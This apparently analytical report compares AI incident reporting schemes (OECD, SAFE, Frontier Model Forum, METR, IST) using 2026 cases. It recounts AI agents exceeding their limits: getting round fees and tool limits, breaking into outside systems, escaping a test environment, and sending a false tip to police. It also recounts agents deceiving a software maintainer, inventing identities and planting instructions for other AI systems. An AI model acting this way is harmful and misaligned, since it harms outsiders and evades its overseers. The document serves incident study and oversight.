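On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour by Claude in the company's tests and in use by its staff. Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

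Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four intrusions. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The word "unintended" is too mild for some of these cases. A model that gets around a fee to obtain data has acted against its developer's intentions, which is a misalignment incident in the usual sense.

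One of the agencies, the Philadelphia police, identified itself the same day and said that Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a public tip site. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the tip on 18 July, when its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

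Anthropic said its Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In the tip, the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the web page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The site's spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

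The police objected mainly to the delay, calling the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". They pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic did not notice the tip until late September, although the search of 481 million transcripts it had described on 9 September included many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Either that search did not include this run, or nobody then considered a false tip comparable to a break-in.

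Anthropic's assessment and the police's complaint are compatible. The tip did very little damage because a spam filter caught it, which Anthropic could not have known until it asked. If a detective had read the tip in July, the police would have needed to hear from Anthropic that week, before anyone spent time looking for a suspect who did not exist. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

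In September Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The October report was part of that effort. Until the criteria are public, outsiders can't tell whether the gap of nearly twelve weeks between the tip and publication was normal or a failure of the process.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has proposed rules that would apply to many organisations at once. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the draft, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. An AI agent had attacked one of these contributors three weeks before the draft was published.

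Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what members would have to report. An event would qualify if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission to

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation problems.

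The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. It came out five days after Anthropic attributed its intrusions to its models' belief that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reported the intrusions anyway, but the rule would matter for a developer inclined to treat such a belief as a reason not to report.

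The table applies SAFE's timetable to those three intrusions. It assumes that the period would have started on 24 July, when Anthropic identified them.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Date for Anthropic | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisations | As soon as possible | As soon as possible | Notified them on 27 July |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 30 July | SAFE did not exist yet |
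| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 23 August | Published on 30 July |
| Provide an update on remedies | 90 days | 22 October | Described its changes on 31 August |

Anthropic was well ahead of the timetable where a comparison is possible, so the timetable looks realistic. The 30-day step also improves on OpenAI's framework for incidents that affect other organisations, although the wording "when appropriate" could let a reluctant company avoid it.

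The first report would be confidential because the alliance wants companies to describe their mistakes frankly. SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and publish recommendations. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations could use. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

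The draft does not formally promise members that their reports won't be used to penalise them, a protection known as a safe harbour. The alliance expects them to take part anyway because security companies already share information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But a company's lawyers may find SAFE reports much harder to accept, because those reports would describe wrongdoing by the company's own agent, while information about attackers usually describes somebody else's.

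In August SAFE was still a request for comments, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes it as a proposal. Membership would be voluntary even if the alliance adopted every rule. The Linux Foundation does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the contributors, and SAFE would be much less useful without them because their agents caused the summer's incidents.

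### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The oldest and most private of these arrangements dates from March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement to share information with one another about risks specific to frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information:

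- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning exploitable flaws in a model. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without authorisation. Members might share the identity of a likely attacker or the signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act autonomously.

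None of these is a category for incidents. The Hugging Face breach involved no attack on a frontier model, so it does not fit the Forum's description of a threat. OpenAI could have shared, as a capability of concern, what the breach revealed about its models' hacking ability and autonomy. It could also have warned the other members about the weakness in its test environment, though that weakness was not in a model. In either case, the other members would have received a technical warning they could act on without knowing who the victim was.

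The Forum's public description does not specify what members may do with the information they receive, such as whether a company may pass a competitor's warning to a government or use it when designing its own products. A developer will share less about a new capability if a rival can gain commercially from the information. The description also includes no deadline for sharing, which fits the Forum's view that sharing should be continuous and separate from formal reporting.

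### Comparing the four schemes

| | Trigger | Deadline | Audience | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A case of misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's reports | Model behaviour that Anthropic considers worth reporting | None announced, though Anthropic has promised criteria | Affected organisations and the public | Anthropic |
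| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, a breach of confidential information, continued probing or certain near misses | Four business days for the first report, 30 days for a public one and 90 for an update | Affected organisations and SAFE, then sometimes the public | Each member, using a shared definition |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | None in the public description | Other member companies | Apparently the company that has the information |

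SAFE and OpenAI's framework would suit different events. SAFE's definition clearly covers the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four intrusions, because each involved unauthorised access to somebody else's system. It probably does not cover the false tip in Philadelphia, because the tip was sent through a form that the police invite anyone to use. OpenAI's framework is broad enough for events like the tip and for cases where a model hides its mistakes without affecting anyone outside the company. A developer could sensibly use both, applying SAFE's rules to anything that reaches an outsider's systems and its own framework to the rest.

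SAFE, like the notification duty that OpenAI proposed in September, might not cover the wiki case, where the posts were on a site that anyone could edit. OpenAI's framework would cover them, but its reports are for the public, and a volunteer who moderates a small website is unlikely to follow OpenAI's research pages.

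## How reports are classified and graded

Once a report arrives, someone has to classify the event it describes and grade its severity. AISI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents under test acted against real people on the internet, is a good example to work through because AISI published exact counts. Several classification schemes have an entry for it and others clearly could, but they differ on whether it counts as an incident.

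### What a classification is for

An agency that sorts reports may be trying to route them, to compare cases or to count trends, and each job needs different information.

To route a report to someone who can act on it, the agency needs to know who is affected, in which country, whether the event is ongoing and which company can stop it. It does not need to know the cause.

Comparing cases takes much more detail. To judge whether her own tests could go wrong as AISI's did, an engineer needs to know which model AISI used, what the agents could access, what AISI had told them to do, who was watching them and what stopped them.

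Counting incidents requires few details about each one, but everyone who fills in the form has to use the same definition and the same unit. A trend line wouldn't need the name of the open-source project that AISI's agent targeted, for example, although that name would be essential for routing the report. A count is also much more meaningful if it's known how many times the event could have happened but didn't.

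### The OECD's 29 criteria

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the closest thing to an international reporting form. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for describing AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its news-based incident monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 more to fill gaps.

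| Group | Criteria | Mandatory ones |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting, supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 1 | None |
| AI model | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 2 | None |
| Other information | 3 | None |

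The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are all optional. A complete report could therefore lack almost everything an agency needs to route it or place it on a timeline. The OECD made few fields mandatory because it wants anyone to be able to report. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, could not have named the developer whose agents were filling it. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator that takes reports from developers, and the framework lets national authorities make more fields mandatory.

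The field for how the AI system relates to the incident has six options, and a submitter can tick several. They are direct cause, contributing factor, the system's failure to act when it should have, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. "Human error" fits AISI's incident well because it includes an operator's incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring, and AISI has admitted to both. "Direct cause" also fits, but less well. Perset and colleagues describe it as a malfunction or an erroneous output, and their example is a self-driving car that misreads a road signal. The same label would apply to an agent that invents people to put pressure on a stranger.

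The field for type of harm is mandatory, so someone reporting a hazard, which has not yet caused harm, presumably has to enter the harm they fear. Anyone who later counts the entries for, say, economic harm would combine actual and potential losses unless they also checked the severity field.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD also runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents and hazards. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure used since November 2024:

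1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and the monitor takes those tagged with AI concepts.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one then labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, working from a summary.
3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles look like hazards, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
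4. Another model writes the title, the summary and fields such as harm type, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The monitor compares the new event with the ten most similar ones it already has, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The label therefore depends partly on how journalists described the incident. All the models named in this procedure are OpenAI's, and they sort news about OpenAI's own incidents. Nothing suggests that this has biased them, but a public body might prefer to avoid the possible conflict of interest.

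OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) labels AISI's case an incident "despite no successful harm". The model-written explanation is that the direct attempts and the pressure on maintainers are enough. This contradicts the OECD's own definitions, in which Perset and Aranda class a near miss as a hazard. It does not look like a one-off mistake, because five days later OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) gave nearly the same reason for a group of cases, some of which other people had contained before any damage.

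The monitor also classifies the break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out during testing as an incident, but this time its reason fits the definition. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that unauthorised access to real companies' systems harmed property, and that the harm "is realized, not just potential". Whether reading a database harms property is debatable, but a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems surely comes close enough.

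The finer categories are applied less consistently than the label. An earlier entry on the same break-ins, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), cites violations of rights and harm to property, but its list of harm types includes rights and reputation and leaves out property. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as disruption of critical infrastructure but lists the harm as economic and reputational. A search of the monitor for attacks on infrastructure or for property damage would therefore return a rather arbitrary selection of entries.

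### The AI Incident Database and the CSET taxonomy

People rather than language models decide what enters the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Incident 1633, which involves AISI's agents, has four reports, including AISI's own.

The AI Incident Database uses a fixed sentence to record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. In this case, the sentence usefully lists OpenAI and Anthropic as developers and AISI as the deployer, a distinction that some of the press missed. Other fields are less precise. The list of implicated AI systems includes GitHub and "supply chains". The entry lists open-source maintainers among those allegedly harmed, although according to its description nobody identified any real-world harm. It also dates the incident to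 26 July, a day after the start date given by AISI.

This database accepts near harms and alleged harms, so it can include an event even if no harm occurred. "Incident" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the OECD's definitions, closer to its practical use in the OECD's monitor.

Editors and researchers can add labels from three further schemes, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. One covers an AI system's goals, methods and failures, and another comes from MIT's repository of AI risks. The most detailed is the harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in it. For example, an annotator records the sector, how independently the system was operating, whether the event involved a child, whether it affected access to public services and whether it violated anyone's rights.

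Incident 1633 shows no labels from any of the three schemes. Under CSET's scheme, the autonomy field would be informative, since the agents were acting without live supervision. Many of the other fields would be empty, because they suit cases such as a system denying people welfare payments or misidentifying a suspect, where the most important facts are who was harmed and on what basis.

Filling in so many fields also takes time. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on a little over 200 annotated incidents, and the database's numbering has since passed 1,600. This small, careful sample was detailed enough for CSET to identify six mechanisms of harm, some intentional and some not, but it would not support a monthly count of incidents.

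### Schemes for techniques and for agents' behaviour

These schemes offer little to a security team that wants to know how an attack worked. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It lists attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve at each stage) and their techniques, such as poisoning training data or planting instructions for a model to read. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. By using the same technique names, separate companies can find out that they faced the same attack.

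ATLAS only partly fits the incident UK AISI reported, because the AI was mostly the attacker. ATLAS does cover the agent's reported attempt to plant instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI systems would pick them up and follow them. Trying to get malicious code into a shared project and inventing identities are old methods that a catalogue of ordinary attacks already covers. Listing the techniques also does not show how much damage followed, or that nobody had ordered the attack.

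A newer scheme grades the agent's conduct, not the damage. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR scored 44 cases from 2026 or shortly before on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and "deception" measures the steps it took to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest those that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review.

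AISI's case would score high on overreach, but probably not at the top, because AISI ended every run within an hour and no agent resisted. Deception is harder to score because the agent lied to a software maintainer, while METR's scale is mainly about hiding things from the people who run the agent. California's reporting law has the same gap for lies told to outsiders.

### Grading severity

A severity grade can reflect the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, how many people were exposed, whether the damage is reversible, and how close the event came to succeeding. The OECD has published a five-step scale, and its reporting framework uses those steps as the options for severity.

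| Step | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An event that could plausibly injure people or harm their health, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate rights, or harm property, communities or the environment |
| Serious hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | An event that has led to one of the harms listed under "hazard" |
| Serious incident | An event that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
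| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

The first two steps of the five-step scale cover potential harm, and the other three cover actual harm. A shop losing £20 because a chatbot misquoted a price is therefore an incident, which ranks one step above a serious hazard, such as an agent almost planting malicious code in widely used software.

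Suppose the agent in AISI's test had done exactly what it did, and other people had reacted differently.

| What happens to the malicious code | Grade by actual harm | Grade by potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer refuses it, as happened | No harm, so no grade | Serious hazard |
| The maintainer accepts it, and one user has to replace a laptop | Incident | Serious hazard |
| It spreads to a hospital, and a patient dies | Serious incident | Serious hazard |

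The grade by actual harm is the right one for deciding who needs help or compensation. The grade by potential harm is the same in every row, so it is more useful for deciding whether the model is safe to run again. However, an optimistic developer could reasonably have chosen plain "hazard" by assuming that few people install the project. Both grades are needed, but a form with one box for severity lets the submitter record only one.

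In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. Each case could result in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". In one case, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. The case would have been discarded based on actual harm alone, but a separate criterion for near misses made it an alert. Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, were discarded.

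For measuring an incident's scale, Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms. Those rules set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. A bank's staff can check these numbers on the day, which is harder to do with a term like "serious harm".

They treat irreversibility as a separate criterion with four questions: whether anyone can contain the problem, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. AISI and GitHub could remove what the agents had left behind, so the answers to the first three questions would be favourable for this incident. If thousands of people had already downloaded the code, even containment might have been impossible.

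Classification schemes are worst at recording how close an event came to succeeding. None of the OECD's 29 criteria covers this. The simplest remedy would be to add a field for what stopped the event, because "a maintainer was suspicious" and "the network blocked it" describe very different levels of safety, even though no harm occurred in either case.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades signs that people are losing control of AI and hardly considers harm. Its scale runs from Level 0, for normal operation, to Level 5, when control has fundamentally failed. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST places the AISI incident, the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins at Level 2. IST considers the AISI incident the most concerning because it combined several signs: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission.

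That reasoning seems inconsistent with IST's own scale. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 4 as including "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case", along with widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. AISI's event belongs at Level 4 if meeting one of those conditions is enough, but falls well short if an event has to meet them all. Two analysts who agree on the facts could therefore grade it two levels apart.

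MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, has the most elaborate grading. It rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Since "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm, AISI's incident should get that rating for all 13. On a related scale from MIT FutureTech, "catastrophic" starts at more than a million deaths. A scale that covers such a wide range may not separate a bad incident at a software company from a much worse one.

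The schemes give these results for the AISI incident. Where a scheme has no published entry, the result is what its rules seem to imply.

| Scheme | Result | Published entry? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Serious hazard | No |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | Serious hazard, caused directly by the AI system and by human error | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incident 1633, with alleged harm | Yes |
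| CSET taxonomy | High autonomy, with few other fields filled | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Covers only the attempt to instruct other AI systems | No |
| METR's two scales | High overreach, with deception unclear | No |
| Gomez and colleagues | Alert, as a near miss | No |
| IST | Level 2 | Yes |
| MIT tracker | Negligible for every kind of harm | No |

A security team could use both the ATLAS entry and METR's scores for the same event without contradiction. The conflict is over the definition of "incident", which matters because it determines what people count.

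### One incident, 10 runs or 19 actions

AISI's test can correctly be counted as one incident, 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action, or 19 such actions. A newspaper or an institute could therefore make the result look larger or smaller by choosing which number to report.

Incidents, actions and runs are useful units for different purposes. This was one incident for routing purposes, because one team had to handle it and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The number of actions is useful to GitHub, which had to find and remove what each action left behind, but it is a poor measure of risk because it mostly reflects how long one agent kept going. Runs are the best unit for calculating a rate, because AISI also published how many runs went as intended.

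| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The five others | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8.2% is an average that depends on how many runs each model got, and it does not describe any model that AISI tested. If AISI had added 122 more runs with the five well-behaved models and found nothing, the rate would have fallen to 4.1% without any model becoming safer.

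The rates for individual models are also uncertain. The other five models had about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run in ten would still have a 39% chance of showing no incidents in nine runs, so the zeros are only weak evidence that those models behave well. The runs also influenced one another, so even the rate for Mythos 5 is less certain than it would be with 43 independent runs.

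Counts also change from one report to another. AISI reports 19 actions in total, 17 of them by Mythos 5, while IST's analysis gives 17 in total and 15 by Mythos 5.

The OECD's monitor has the problem on a larger scale. It held about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, according to the OECD, but an entry does not always correspond to a single incident. Anthropic's break-ins have at least two entries of their own and seem to be part of a third, which also covers the Hugging Face breach for a second time. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, and companies rarely finish releasing their accounts of an incident that quickly. Some entries also combine incidents. AISI's incident shares an entry with a case at Meta, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers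 more than 300 incidents, which a project called the Loss of Control Observatory had counted in July. OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) is about a product, a model that had only just gone on sale.

Merging related events helps when they have a common cause. The EU's financial rules require firms to add together incidents with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI. Their example is the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Grading each image separately might never produce a severe rating.

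Some harms do not occur as distinct events that can be merged. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This has no starting point and no single case to file. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. That seems sensible, but it only works if companies agree on what they are measuring, and each now uses its own terms.

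### How far coders agree

Two people who read the same report may grade it differently. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

The best available figure for how well reviewers agree on severity is low. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It was 0.31 for the severity of harm, which statisticians conventionally call "fair", and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Ten incidents is a small sample, though each got ten severity ratings, one for each kind of harm that the tracker then used. Kappa can also be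 low even when reviewers mostly agree, if most of the ratings are the same. That may well have been the case here, because few incidents cause ten kinds of harm.

MIT then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. With the original instructions, several models matched the human baseline for severity, but four did worse than chance on EU risk levels. After MIT rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five of the tracker's classification schemes. The result may not hold for other incidents, because MIT had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test. MIT plans to repeat the test on a new set.

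Matching a human expert is a modest standard when two experts agree this little. A language model can apply the same criteria more consistently across thousands of reports, which matters for tracking trends, but consistency varies between models. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated attempts 94% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. In an earlier check of the tool behind the tracker, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale.

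Annotators agree much more when the question is narrower. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations responded to incidents, with a kappa of 0.76. It fell to 0.17 for one unusual category, protections against conflicts of interest. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for engineers who sorted the causes of AI service outages into four groups. The engineers had first-hand records of what had broken and a rulebook that two of them had tested and revised.

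These studies used different material and slightly different statistics, so the exact gaps between their results don't mean much. But it is plausible that engineers with logs and four clear options agree, while readers judging from news reports how bad an incident was do not. A regulator that wants consistent grades would probably gain more from better evidence and simpler categories than from a better language model.

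### What news coverage leaves out

Most public counts of AI incidents start from news reports. The OECD says its monitor probably captures only some events. MIT gives a similar warning about its tracker because people choose what to submit to the AI Incident Database.

The missing cases are probably not random. Both collections include AISI's incident because AISI published it, and Anthropic's break-ins because Anthropic searched its own records and announced what it found. A developer that never searched would have fewer incidents listed, and confidential reports to California's emergency agency appear in neither collection. The monitor's count can therefore rise because companies have become more honest about their incidents.

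Changing media interest also affects the count. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage grows for some, shrinks for others and fluctuates for the rest. A theme's share may shrink because the theme has become less dangerous or only because it is no longer new. The OECD also notes that incidents have attracted more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news, so whether the trend is up or down depends on whether coverage is measured in total or as a share of AI news.

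One comparison suggests that the distortion could be large. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models by asking experts. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking with one based on recorded incidents. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.20 and a margin of error that includes zero. Prompt injection ranked first among experts but twelfth by recorded incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts and second by incidents.

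Visibility could explain a good part of the gap. Anyone can see that a chatbot has said something false, and a journalist can check it. But a successful prompt injection may look like an ordinary error to the victim, and the company that works out what happened has little reason to tell a reporter. Another possible explanation is that the experts worry too much about the attacks they find interesting.

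The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit directly. At NIST's workshop in May, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed going further. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) uses aviation and cybersecurity as models, since investigators in those fields get first-hand accounts. Turri suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with a channel for anonymous reports, and would link each incident to a public register of AI systems. The register would also list systems that have never had an incident, which a collection of news stories cannot do.

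## Near misses, investigations and protection for those who report

Many proposals for AI incident reporting, including Turri's, borrow from aviation. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, of the research organisation RAND, compared aviation with eight other industries to see which arrangements might suit AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (November 2025), they break a reporting system down into seven choices. The table shows these choices for the confidential system that American pilots use and for California's SB 53.

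| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of each |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers to Cal OES, with a separate channel for the public |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
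| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | Only the recipient | The state, but not the public |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | NASA analyses reports and warns of hazards | Review, sharing with other agencies and a yearly summary |

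Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, to mean a flaw in a system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world. For example, if a pharmacy agent accepts anyone's claim to be a doctor, that flaw is a hazard in the laboratory and becomes a situation when the agent starts handling real prescriptions.

Proposals for AI often leave some of these choices open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles against their list, and only three covered all seven items. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity.

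### Lessons from nine industries

Besides aviation, Wei and Heim studied nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. An agency that wants to learn from mistakes needs people to report them voluntarily, and people are less willing to do so if the same agency can fine them, so an industry that wants both learning and accountability usually needs two systems.

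Accountability can work well where the law requires reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumers there made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft, possibly because having to report breaches made companies more careful. The study also found that some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to stay silent about the theft of a model's weights, because it requires them to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

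Useful information about an incident is often spread among several people. By one estimate, American aviation authorities hear of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of them and add detail to another 7%. Sources of information about pesticide incidents include farm workers, poison control centres and hospitals.

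Members of the public are less likely to report a problem to a government than to a company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. An AI agency that relies on direct reports from the public will probably miss most of the problems people notice, unless companies have to pass complaints on.

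It also helps if people don't have to work out which agency to contact. The US Coast Guard runs a single centre that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. A similar centre could have helped the volunteer who was deleting agents' messages from DseWiki. American cybersecurity, by contrast, has at least 45 reporting requirements spread over 22 federal agencies.

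### How aviation does it

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and pilots, but it chose NASA, which cannot punish them, to run the system. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

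Reporting gives pilots only limited immunity. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. Under its policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but the FAA may still find that a violation occurred. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA regularly uses the reports to warn the industry about hazards, and Wei and Heim note that some of the information was not available elsewhere. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but has no regulatory power either. The board lets outside parties take part in its investigations, and companies cooperate partly to get access to its findings.

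American railways tried to copy the pilots' reporting system and largely failed. NASA runs both systems, so railway workers had the same trusted recipient for their reports as pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing the pilots' system, and labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI companies have almost no unions, and they compete over much of the information a useful report would contain.

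Because there are so few frontier developers, they could quickly agree to join a reporting system, but their reports could not be made anonymous. NASA can conceal which pilot filed a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas a developer would be one of six. A report that mentioned 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the industry.

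It is also unclear who would take NASA's role. CAISI is the nearest American equivalent because it has technical expertise and no power to punish. But developers who have read about CAISI staff reporting informally to the White House may trust it less than pilots trust NASA.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI, the AI governance think tank, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, companies' own announcements, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

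1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
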